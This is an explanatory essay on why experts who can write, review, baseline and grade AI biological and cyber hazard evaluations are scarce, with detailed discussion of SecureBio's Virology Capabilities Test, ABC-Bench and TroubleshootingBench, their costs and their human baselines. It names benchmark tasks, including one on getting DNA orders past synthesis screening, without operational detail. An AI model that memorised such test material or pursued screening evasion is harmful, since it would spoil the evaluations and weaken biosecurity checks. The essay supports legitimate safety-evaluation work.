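# The shortage of experts who can build and grade biological and cyber hazard tests for AI

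## Which experts a hazard evaluation needs, and for what

A hazard evaluation tests whether an AI model has, or gives its users, abilities that could cause serious biological or cyber harm. For example, it may check whether a chatbot's advice would help a student work out why a virus culture failed, or whether a model can break into a practice network unaided. AI developers run these tests before releasing models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. The tests depend on domain experts, people whose training or work in the hazardous field qualifies them to write, check, answer or grade the material. They include virologists, biosecurity specialists and offensive-security professionals, who attack computer systems with the owners' consent to find weak points.

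Developers test largely because they have said they will. In a frontier AI safety framework, a company lists in advance the abilities it would not accept in a model without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The tests help the company judge whether a new model has one of these abilities and so needs stronger protections. An unclear result can also lead a company to strengthen protections. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model to be over the threshold for them.

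Governments need test results to judge how much caution to demand. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, that public authorities need thorough evidence to avoid too much caution as well as too little.

### The forms of test

The benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model, is the easiest form of evaluation to repeat. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. Others give the model software tools and a job to finish. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets three tasks that require both biology and programming. Cyber benchmarks usually consist of capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained hacking exercises that the model solves by finding a hidden string. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, reports in *Frontier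 Capability Assessments* (2025) that developers can finish an assessment made up mostly of automated benchmarks within days. Experts are needed earlier, to write the questions, which can then be reused for each new model until all the good models score near the top. Benchmarks leave out context, and the Forum acknowledges that capture-the-flag tasks cover only limited aspects of real attacks.

In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker and probe the model to see how far it would help someone with bad intentions. They can work without a fixed script, so a virologist can follow up a promising answer or notice that a fluent one contains a fatal mistake. However, the virologist has to return to test the next model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty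 and colleagues (2026) argue that red teaming can establish that a dangerous answer exists, but on its own gives no stable basis for deciding whether the model helps non-experts in general.

An uplift trial compares what people achieve with an AI model against what they achieve without it, typically by giving some novices the model and others only ordinary internet search. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, participants wrote plans but did not carry them out. Other trials take place in wet labs, where people physically handle biological materials. Bengio and colleagues explain that even there the work has to be a harmless stand-in, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because a realistic trial could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests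 that developers might run them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, instead of once per model.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model or person attempts a multi-step attack. The attacker has to explore the network, find a way from one machine to the next and coordinate the whole sequence of steps, which a capture-the-flag task doesn't require. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used five ranges at OpenAI and noted that even these were simpler than a real company's systems. Building a range is closer to engineering than to setting an exam, because somebody has to construct the machines, plant believable weaknesses and confirm that a route to the target exists.

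### The jobs

All of these tests start with experts deciding which abilities matter through threat modelling, in which they work through the ways an attack could unfold and identify the bottlenecks, the steps at which people without training would fail. If most amateurs would fail for lack of laboratory skill, the test should measure how much a model helps with that skill. If the experts pick the wrong bottleneck, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in another way. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), a submission to the US government, recommended people with laboratory experience or formal scientific training for threat modelling. One adviser is probably too few, because specialists disagree. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, on how widely experts differ about the size of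 the biological threat from AI.

Benchmarks need many question writers, whereas a trial or a cyber range can run on a few elaborate scenarios. In biology, the most informative questions test tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing the work and seldom write down. A writer who has never done the procedure can't supply that knowledge. For one OpenAI benchmark, Wallace and colleagues had scientists write out procedures that they had used in the laboratory and that couldn't be found online, then introduce errors for the model to diagnose.

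A reviewer checks that the official answer is right and that the question has only one reading. SecureBio, the non-profit that built the Virology Capabilities Test, describes the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The paper describes double-blind review, in which the writer and reviewer don't know each other's identity. The reviewer has to be another person with roughly the writer's speciality, which is awkward in a subfield where everyone knows everyone. Capture-the-flag tasks are easier to review because a second person can run the intended solution and check whether it produces the flag string.

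Experts are also needed to show what a score means. A score of 40% on a virology test could be very poor or better than most virologists would get, and the only way to find out is to give virologists the test. The people who take it are called baseliners, and their scores or times form the human baseline, which is useful for both benchmarks and cyber ranges. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the result depends on the time allowed, access to outside resources, incentives and the baseliners' level of expertise. Some developers don't collect a baseline. Wallace and colleagues stated that they had none for their cyber tests, but expected that a cybersecurity professional could solve every range and most of the capture-the-flag tasks. They may well have been right, but outsiders have no baseline data to check this against.

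Multiple-choice answers and hidden strings need no human grader. Open-ended answers and plans must be graded by a person or a program using a rubric, the written criteria for awarding points. An expert normally has to write the rubric, even when a program applies it. Red teaming and planning trials depend most on expert grading. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recounts that Google had specialists judge whether early Gemini models had accurately answered 50 adversarial questions. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, each plan needed four to six separate scorings by experts. Graders also disagree, so McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report who the graders were, how they worked and how closely they agreed.

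The last job, running a trial, is needed mainly in uplift studies. The participants are novices, but someone who knows the field has to confirm that they are. Gupta and colleagues required participants in the biological part to have completed at least one relevant college course and excluded anyone with a degree in the subject. Staff checked every registrant by hand. A wet-lab trial also needs laboratory supervision.

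One expert can't do all of these jobs for the same question. The writer can't review it, and neither the writer nor the reviewer can answer it without having seen it before. A well-made question therefore needs at least three experts, although they can swap roles on the next one.

### What studies have required

Published criteria for "expert" differ a good deal, and they are much more specific in biology than in cyber. Wallace and colleagues had no cyber baseliners, so they needed no criterion for them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) provides a general criterion, but it classifies potential attackers, not evaluators. Its tiers are based on what attackers already know and apply to cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It draws on a typology by Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) in which a sub-expert has advanced theoretical knowledge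 and an expert also has practical experience.

| Study | Role | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, Virology Capabilities Test | Question writers | Virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research |
| Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's biology tests | Baseliners | PhD in a relevant biological discipline and at least one year of wet-lab work |
| Liu and colleagues, ABC-Bench | Baseliners | PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience; at least one year of molecular biology or cloning; at least two years of Python |
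| Gupta and colleagues, Amazon's study | Technical graders | One of: a PhD in the relevant field, complete or at an advanced stage; specific weapons expertise; for radiological and nuclear plans, decades in technical roles at a reactor |
| Gupta and colleagues, Amazon's study | Operational graders | One of: a PhD on the tactics of terrorists, organised crime or violent non-state groups, complete or at an advanced stage; substantial peer-reviewed work on the topic; significant military, intelligence or police experience in it, typically ten years or more |
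| *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* | Expert attackers in any hazard field, cyber included | Advanced theory combined with practical experience |

A second-year doctoral student could write questions for SecureBio but would not qualify as a baseliner at OpenAI. The gap is smaller in practice, since SecureBio's writers averaged just under six years of research experience. Still, two reports that a model "outperforms experts" may be about rather different people, and Liu and colleagues say there is no consensus on who counts as an expert. The cyber entry is the least usable because it gives no years of experience, certificate or type of job that a recruiter could use to screen applications.

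Amazon's two panels also show that some kinds of expertise apply to more fields than others. Knowledge of how police interrupt a plot is useful whatever the weapon, and Gupta and colleagues shared their operational experts across all four fields. Apart from a large overlap between radiological and nuclear specialists, the technical experts stayed in their own field, so extra chemists would not relieve a shortage of virologists.

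### Why the usable pool is smaller than the profession

Someone who meets a criterion in the table is not necessarily available. One obstacle is that tests often require skills that people seldom have together. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a theoretical paper, names four requirements for writing good test items: domain expertise, judgement that is hard to reduce to rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing evaluations. It calls the people who have all four the "evaluative 1%", a label rather than a measured figure, and treats their rarity as a permanent feature of how expertise develops. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study from outside the hazard fields, offers some support. It describes experts who struggled to help design grading criteria because they knew little about AI. They began to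 understand what an AI grader did only after the team showed them sample scores with the grader's explanations.

The claim looks too strong for question writing, though. When SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether they used language models in their own work, all said no. They supplied the virology, SecureBio supplied the test design, and the best model of the time still got fewer than half the questions right. A team can divide the skills among its members, but a baseliner who works alone needs all of them, which is why Liu and colleagues had to find biologists who could also program.

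Secrecy about hazardous material also limits which experts can help. SecureBio left out a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous to include. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) distinguishes public biology tests from private ones whose tasks correspond directly to harmful agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. Even a well-qualified specialist can't review or reuse a private test without access to it. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports and give them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which then adds its own statement. This seems to me a sensible way to protect the material, but it adds to the work of a small group that already has plenty to check.

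Bengio and colleagues note that some of the relevant information is also classified, particularly information about how states use AI. Anyone who works with it needs a security clearance, which commonly depends on citizenship and a lengthy background check. The person who knows a given virus best may be a foreign postdoctoral researcher who is ineligible. Confidentiality agreements can exclude other experts. A developer that shares an unreleased model will usually want one signed, and an academic who needs to publish or a consultant whose employer has contracts with a rival may be unable to sign.

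Conflicts of interest matter most when a test is meant to convince outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models. The same concern applies to an outside expert who owns shares in a developer or depends on it for consulting work. Ordinary research collaboration can also create a conflict. The specialists who helped Gupta and colleagues define their criteria are co-authors of the paper alongside Amazon staff, so they could not later serve as independent reviewers of the study.

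The effects of these filters compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that a field has 1,000 professionals. Half have recent hands-on experience of the right kind, and one in five of those 500 also has the second skill that the test needs, which leaves 100. Of those, 60 can get a clearance, 40 of the 60 can sign the confidentiality agreement, and 30 of the 40 have no conflict of interest. Only 3% of the field remains, even though no single filter removed more than four-fifths of the people who reached it.

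If the organisers pair each specialist with a programmer and stop requiring a second skill, the pool grows from 30 to 150. If they keep that requirement but design the test so that nobody needs a clearance, it grows only to 50. These figures treat the requirements as independent, but in practice they overlap. Scientists at a government defence laboratory may have both the hands-on experience and the clearance, so the true pool could be larger than the estimate. It could be smaller if the specialists who understand AI best already work for an AI company.

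## Writing the questions: the Virology Capabilities Test and its supplier

SecureBio had to recruit the writers for its Virology Capabilities Test from this small pool. It found many of them through cold emails, although it struggled to fit the project's background into a message that would interest a stranger. Explaining the project in person was easier, and staff described it to dozens of virologists at the 43rd annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. These conversations led to considerable interest and later participation.

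### From 500 questions to 322

The writers drew on their own experiments. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The multiple-choice version lists four to ten statements per question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's current flagship model, a response earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Guessing is unlikely to succeed under this rule, because a question with four statements has 16 possible selections and one with ten has 1,024.

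All-or-nothing marking also makes the answer key harder to write. The 322 questions in the finished test contain between 1,288 and 3,220 statements, and the experts have to be right about every one. If a writer and a reviewer together judged 98% of statements correctly (an invented figure), a question with seven statements would have a fully correct key only 87% of the time. SecureBio's double-blind reviewers edited the questions as well as checking them, but SecureBio later noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the official answer.

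In the last filtering step, SecureBio had non-experts try the questions with web search and removed the ones they could answer. A model that answers such a question gives a novice no more help than a search engine would. Using non-experts saves scarce expert labour, but if SecureBio ran the steps in the order it lists them, a writer and a reviewer had already spent time on each question removed here.

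The 68 experts contributed over 500 questions, of which at most 64% were kept. The final test has 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 in text only. SecureBio doesn't say how many questions were removed by reviewers and how many by web search. On average, each expert submitted at least 7.4 questions, and about 4.7 of them reached the final test. At that rate, an organiser who wants 100 usable questions would need to commission at least 155.

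The number of contributors is in some doubt. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published by AI Frontiers the week the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio released the test, gives 57 expert virologists instead of 68. Possibly 68 people submitted questions and only 57 had any accepted, but that explanation appears in neither account. With 57 contributors, the average rises to 5.6 surviving questions each.

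The best available figure for the test's cost is an outside estimate of $0.4 million, or about $1,240 per surviving question. It comes from a personal post by a researcher who had helped to run a laboratory trial, published in February 2026 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. At an assumed $100 an hour, $1,240 would buy about 12 hours of expert time to write and review each surviving question and its share of the rejected ones. The virologists would have worked fewer hours if the estimate includes SecureBio's own staff and the non-expert testers, and could have worked more if they accepted a lower rate.

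This was cheap by the same post's figures, which put the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and LAB-Bench, a broader biology benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, at $2.9 million. However, the METR post points out that models now beat most benchmarks within months, which raises the cost per useful year. The Virology Capabilities Test is an extreme case. SecureBio found that a model released in February 2024, more than a year before the test came out, outscored the median virologist. The test therefore never provided reassurance that the leading models were worse than experts, though it could still be used to rank them and track their progress.

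The Virology Capabilities Test has also needed maintenance, which takes some expert time even after a benchmark is finished. By July 2026 SecureBio had a second version, VCT-V2, with 279 questions, of which 107 are text only. Since the original had 101 text-only questions, at least six of the 107 must be new or adapted from questions with images.

### One supplier and its customers

In *SecureBio AI*, a review of SecureBio's work in 2025, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say that model cards or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all cite the organisation's evaluations. They run SecureBio and its AI team, so this is the supplier's own account, and a citation in a risk framework may mean less than running the test on a model. Other sources support parts of the account. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* includes a chart of Claude's scores on the virology test. *Biological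 weapons development*, a page on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI abilities, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in which the company described the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

When Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published biological tests of eight developers in June 2025 for *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the Virology Capabilities Test was already among the three most common public benchmarks, about two months after its release. They also found that xAI had published nothing about biological testing. If both accounts are right, xAI first cited SecureBio's work in the second half of that year. A ready-made test makes it much easier for a developer to start testing, because the developer doesn't have to recruit virologists.

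Mueller and Donoughe also report that SecureBio licensed evaluations to several leading laboratories, which they don't name. It won a research contract from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a part in a contract to deliver biological evaluations to the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models in Europe. SecureBio tripled its AI team in a year to do this work. The field remained small, though. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai (2025), a member of that team, called SecureBio "one of the few organizations" doing such work.

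SecureBio's newer tests require rarer knowledge. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on routine methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 on work with the pathogens that worry biosecurity experts most. World-Class Biology has 96 open-ended questions. In a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio describes it as testing knowledge that only a handful of experts in the world have. Those experts are also best placed to write the questions and check the rubrics. As models pass the tests that ordinary specialists can write, the supplier has to recruit from an ever smaller group.

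Recent model documents contain a lot of this material and name other suppliers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the first model from Reflection AI, which lets anyone download its models. The Anthropic row relies on *SecureBio*, an unofficial online summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, so it deserves less weight than the other two rows.

| Model document | SecureBio material | Other biology suppliers |
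|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI | Original virology test, run by OpenAI; both versions of it, two other knowledge tests and several agentic tasks, run by SecureBio | FutureHouse, Gryphon Scientific, Dyno Therapeutics, Velocity Bio, unnamed academic scientists |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Text-only part of VCT-V2, three other knowledge tests, two ABC-Bench tasks, a refusal test | Nemesys Insights |
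| Claude Mythos Preview card, as summarised in *SecureBio* | Virology test, a DNA-screening test, long virology tasks | Deloitte and Signature Science, as co-developers of the long tasks |

Reflection AI depends on SecureBio the most. All seven of its automated biology tests come from SecureBio. Its only other biology test is a small planning trial in which 20 novices used one of two models. Nemesys Insights, the firm behind Amazon's study, built the trial's scoring rubric with its own experts and two outside specialists. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero, so the trial provided very little information about the difference between the models.

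OpenAI has more suppliers, but it may be becoming more dependent on SecureBio. It uses four in-house tests to judge whether a model could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. One is SecureBio's virology test, and another adapts 108 questions from FutureHouse. OpenAI wrote the third with Gryphon Scientific and built the fourth itself. Both of these may have become too easy, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. If it does so without replacing them, SecureBio will supply one of the two remaining tests, rather than one of four.

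OpenAI has gone to different people to test for a higher level of risk, which is whether a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat. Velocity Bio, a company that runs laboratory measurements for drug discovery, supplied unpublished data on 411 small changes to a human protein. The model sees the results for about half of them and has to predict the rest. The experimental results serve as the answer key, so experts don't have to agree on one. Scientists were still needed to run the experiments, and OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help decide what score would be worrying on this test and two others like it.

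SecureBio also works as an outside examiner. It had access to unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Running its benchmarks took little new expert judgement, but three of its scientists also questioned the model by hand for about 22 hours in total. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later OpenAI model, SecureBio says it kept control of its methods and thanks OpenAI for the opportunity to test. Such thanks are ordinary, but an examiner that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to stay on good terms. SecureBio's policy essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* acknowledges more broadly that access varies between developers, that the companies often decide the scope of the testing, and that no rule makes them act on the findings.

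Another overlap, between SecureBio's filter lists and its refusal test, gets less attention. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio gave developers lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data, and that several leading models were built using those lists. According to Reflection AI, SecureBio based its refusal test, BioTIER, on its own classification of what to refuse and what to filter. If the filter lists follow the same classification, a topic missing from the classification could stay in a model's training data and also be absent from the refusal test.

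### Why five reports are not five checks

Developers that use the same test share its mistakes. If the virologists misjudged a technique when they wrote the answer key, every developer grades its model against that mistake. If SecureBio left out a skill that an attacker would need, none of them measures it. Developers may also share the pass mark. OpenAI's threshold of 31% on the virology test comes from the scores of SecureBio's panel of virologists, and Reflection AI took its human comparison figures for three other knowledge tests from SecureBio. Developers can add their own errors when they run the test, for example through the prompt or the number of attempts.

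The effective number of independent reports is one way to put a size on this. Suppose that *n* reports all estimate the same thing, such as how much today's leading models would help a novice in a virology laboratory. Their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two reports have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If σ² is the variance of one report's error, the variance of the average is (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). For independent reports it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

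n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, the five developers on SecureBio's list give n_eff = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Their five reports together count as little more than one independent report. Adding developers barely changes this, since ten would give 1.22 and no number could take the result above 1/ρ, which is 1.25. Reducing the correlation has a much larger effect, and with ρ at 0.2 the original five would count as 2.8 independent reports.

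The calculation applies only to the shared test, not to the whole system card. OpenAI's assessment also includes laboratory predictions, question sets from other suppliers and its own red teaming, which a mistake in SecureBio's answer key would not affect. OpenAI's whole assessment is therefore probably less correlated with another developer's than their virology scores are. Reflection AI's biology assessment has much less protection against such a mistake. The virology test appears twice in OpenAI's card, as an internal result and under external evaluation, so a reader could easily count the same evidence twice. SecureBio's run is a useful check on whether OpenAI administered the test properly, but not on whether the questions measure the right thing.

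### What the shared test makes possible

The same correlation helps when comparing models. If the errors in two reports each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference between the results has an error variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ). This is 2σ² for unrelated tests and a fifth of that, 0.4σ², when ρ is 0.8. A mistake in the answer key lowers both models' scores by about the same amount, so most of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

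Anthropic ran its own trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Ho and Berg point out that, without a common test, outsiders couldn't tell how OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of broadly similar ability, would have done in that trial. They regard benchmarks as the only evaluations that are easy to compare numerically across developers and over time. They thought the virology test was the most informative of the three most common benchmarks, because it tests practical know-how that matters for work with animal viruses. They also argue that developers have an incentive to test too little or to under-report, which is a reason to prefer questions written by outsiders.

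SecureBio's results for successive OpenAI models show the benefit. On the original test, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol about 54% and GPT-6 Astra 57.8%, all within about five months. Reflection AI could likewise compare Beam with 12 other models, and Beam tied for third on the text-only virology questions.

As SecureBio argues in its policy essay, though, scores are only comparable if everyone runs the test the same way. At present, evaluators run it differently. Reflection AI tested Beam on the 107 text-only questions of the second version, while SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on all 322 questions of the first. Both models scored 52%, but we can't tell from those scores which is better at virology.

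Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. OpenAI reports two scores for Astra on the 322 questions, 55.78% without adjustment and 63.11% if every refusal counts as a success. It uses the second as a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. If refused questions earned nothing in the first score, Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding those, as SecureBio does, would give about 60.2%. SecureBio's own figure was 57.8%, perhaps because it tested an earlier version of the model or used different settings. The same set of answers can produce scores more than seven points apart, a larger difference than the gain from GPT-5.5 to Astra in SecureBio's series. A shared test therefore needs shared rules for running it, which take far less expert time to write than another 322 questions.

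### What a second test would take

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, a paper by a competitor (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025), makes the strongest case for a different kind of test. It argues that large collections of separate questions can mislead, because a model might fail 75% of them and still answer the 25% that together explain how to complete one dangerous task. The model's score of 25% would then be falsely reassuring. The paper also argues that existing benchmarks give too little weight to low-skilled attackers and to the non-biological parts of a plot, such as avoiding detection.

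They propose starting from the attack, dividing it into broad categories, then into elements and tasks, before writing the questions an attacker might ask at each point. This lets an evaluator see whether a model's correct answers cluster around one task. Their main example of the older approach is WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but some of their criticism also applies to the virology test, because it covers laboratory troubleshooting and not the rest of a plot. Ackerman and most of his co-authors work for Nemesys Insights and the others for Frontier Design Group, so they have a commercial interest in finding fault with existing tests, but their argument about averages still holds.

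Their first version covers only bacteria, so it usefully complements a test about viruses. A second, independent virology test would be harder to arrange. The $0.4 million is a small sum for a leading AI company, but the organiser would also need dozens of virologists. Ideally, these would be people who hadn't written for SecureBio, because those who had would probably bring the same assumptions about what matters and which answer is right. If a new supplier recruited the same 68 people, ρ would fall by less than the change of supplier suggests.

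Developers share a supplier partly because virologists are scarce, but also because a shared test lets them compare their results with their rivals' and may be more convincing to outsiders. A developer might well choose SecureBio's test over writing its own questions even if virologists were plentiful. A second supplier with a good product also soon ends up working for more than one developer, as Nemesys Insights already has for Amazon and Reflection AI.

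## Measuring human experts for comparison: ABC-Bench and TroubleshootingBench

GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench and 41.4% on ProtocolQA, two tests in which a model has to work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. OpenAI counts only the TroubleshootingBench score as above its expert threshold, because biologists found ProtocolQA much easier. A biologist at the 80th percentile scored 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench and 54% on ProtocolQA.

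The result of a comparison therefore depends on which experts set the baseline. Weaker biologists would lower the threshold and make the same model look more dangerous, while stronger ones would make it look safer. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from across AI evaluation. They concluded that current methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support the frequent claims of "super-human" performance.

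### The virologists who averaged 22.1%

The human baseline for the Virology Capabilities Test comes from 36 virologists. SecureBio gave each of them questions in their stated areas of expertise, which should have helped, but they averaged only 22.1%.

The all-or-nothing marking probably explains part of this. If a virologist judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all the statements right in a seven-statement question is *p*⁷, which is 22% when *p* is about 0.81. So an average virologist could judge about four in five statements correctly and still fail most of the questions.

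SecureBio also points out that each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual experts missed this consensus more often than it had expected. It attributes the models' success to training data that contains the views of a great many specialists, which makes a model's answer resemble a poll of the field. By the same arithmetic, if five virologists each judge about 81% of statements correctly and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right about 95% of the time. On questions with seven statements, the group would score 68%, more than Astra's 57.8% in SecureBio's own run. Real colleagues would gain less because people with similar training make similar mistakes.

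A model that beats expert virologists on this test has therefore beaten virologists working alone. That seems a fair comparison for someone who has no colleagues to ask. It is less useful for judging what a working laboratory would gain, since the virologist who wrote SecureBio's account remembers routinely taking failed experiments to several colleagues.

OpenAI does use a group baseline for the 60 multiple-choice questions that it wrote with Gryphon Scientific. The experts' most common answer is correct on 80% of the questions, and OpenAI uses that score as the threshold. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI scored GPT-Rosalind-6 similarly, by taking its most frequent answer over 32 attempts. This model is a version of Astra that refuses fewer questions and is meant for approved life-science organisations. It scored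 78.3%, just below the experts' 80%, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole virology test, above the 31% threshold that OpenAI estimates an 80th-percentile expert would score, but SecureBio ranked it at only the 75th percentile of the virologists. This is probably because SecureBio compared the model with each virologist on that virologist's own questions, and some people's questions were easier than others'. A model can therefore pass the threshold without beating 80% of the experts. The questions may also have changed while the threshold stayed the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes 350 virology questions and the Astra card, two months later, describes 322, but both use 31%.

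### ABC-Bench: biologists who had to write code

Liu and colleagues built ABC-Bench at SecureBio, with one co-author from Active Site, an organisation that runs laboratory trials. Its three tasks are designing pieces of DNA for assembly (Fragment Design), getting a DNA order past manufacturers' safety checks (Screening Evasion) and programming a laboratory robot (Liquid Handling Robot). A program scores the submissions and gives partial credit. Anthropic and OpenAI cited results on these tasks in their model cards in 2025, a year before the paper came out.

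The team recruited baseliners through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and checked their résumés. It paid $200 per finished task and limited each task to five hours. Baseliners could use the internet but not AI. To enforce the ban on AI, the team used Upwork's screenshots of their work and compared their submissions with AI models' answers.

| Task | Baseliners | Experts' mean score | AI models' mean scores |
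|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Screening Evasion | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78, from the four models that didn't refuse nearly everything |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The baseliners spent 175 hours on the three tasks. Divided among the 34 submissions in the table, that is 5.1 hours each, slightly over the limit, so the total may include two incomplete submissions that the team excluded. Either way, most people used nearly all their time. They earned about $40 an hour, so the whole baseline cost about $7,000 in fees, making it one of the cheapest pieces of expert work in this field. The low rate may have put off the people with the most relevant experience.

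Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert on every task it was willing to attempt. This result is weaker than it sounds, because their percentile ranks imply that the median expert scored close to zero on one task, Fragment Design. A model that scored 0.75 on that task ranked ahead of seven of the 12 experts, while a model that scored 0.76 ranked ahead of 11, so four experts must have scored about 0.75. A model with a perfect score still ranked ahead of only 11, so one expert must have had a perfect score too. Those five scores add up to about 4.0. The mean for all 12 experts was 0.33, which also gives a total of about 4.0, so the other seven must have scored close to zero.

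The median expert on this task thus scored roughly zero. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, more than twice the experts' mean, but five of the 12 experts did at least as well. The Screening Evasion scores follow a similar pattern, since the seven lowest scorers among the 13 can have averaged at most about 0.04.

Liu and colleagues found that those biologists made mistakes in both biology and programming. They corrected simple slips such as bad indentation before scoring but left logic errors in place. They suspect that the format held some baseliners back, because a biologist would normally tackle Fragment Design or Screening Evasion with specialised design software or by hand rather than by writing a Python script. Baseliners made coding errors despite having the required two years of Python experience.

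The models and the experts also had different instructions. For Fragment Design, the experts had to submit a function that would work on whatever DNA sequence the scorers supplied, so an expert whose code had a hidden fault could lose all credit without seeing the faulty output. The models received the sequence itself and submitted the finished fragments, which they could inspect first. But the experts' instructions contained more hints about the biology and the method. The team later removed these hints because newer models did better without them. It also revised the robot task after the experts had finished.

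McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose this sort of difference between the human test and the AI test. ABC-Bench does this for its two less sensitive tasks by printing both sets of instructions. The paper does not explain why it ranks two models at the 90th percentile on the robot task, a rank that is possible with ten baseliners but not with nine.

The baseline supports a narrower claim, that current models write this kind of code better than most freelance biologists who can program. It doesn't show that they design DNA better than a biologist using familiar tools. Liu and colleagues recommend letting future baseliners work in their usual way and testing other types of expert. They also think early feedback would have raised scores, because some people would have spent less time on background research and more on checking their answers. Testing each new type of expert would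 take about another 175 hours, assuming a group of the same size working at the same pace.

### TroubleshootingBench: a threshold from 12 people

TroubleshootingBench, which Wallace and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in August 2025, avoids the programming problem because its questions need only short written answers. The scientists who wrote the test submitted more than 100 laboratory protocols. After experts checked one another's work, OpenAI kept 52 protocols with three questions each, or 156 questions in total.

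OpenAI then recruited 12 independent biologists with PhDs and tested them on one question per protocol. If every biologist answered all 52 questions, at an assumed 15 minutes each, the exercise took 156 hours in total, close to the figure for ABC-Bench. Testing them on all 156 questions would have taken 468 hours.

This design differs from SecureBio's in an important way. The baseliners came from virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering. If they all answered the same questions, a virologist would have spent much of the time on procedures from other fields. Specialists working only in their own field would probably do better, so the 36.4% threshold may understate what experts can do. A model that passes it has beaten a good biologist on a broad set of problems, which is a lower standard than beating the right specialist on each one.

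Wallace and colleagues give the baseliners' fields and minimum laboratory experience, but not their pay, their individual scores, the time allowed or whether they could search the web. The 36.4% threshold is slightly puzzling because no whole number of correct answers out of 52 gives that percentage (18 is 34.6% and 19 is 36.5%). Perhaps OpenAI interpolated between two people's scores, or some baseliners skipped questions.

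The use of the 80th percentile also needs justification. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a brief one whenever human scores are summarized by something other than the mean or the measure used for the model's score, and OpenAI gives none in its descriptions of TroubleshootingBench. On the virology test, moving from the mean to the 80th percentile raises the threshold from 22.1% to 31%. A more capable model can stay below a higher threshold, so the mean is the more cautious choice.

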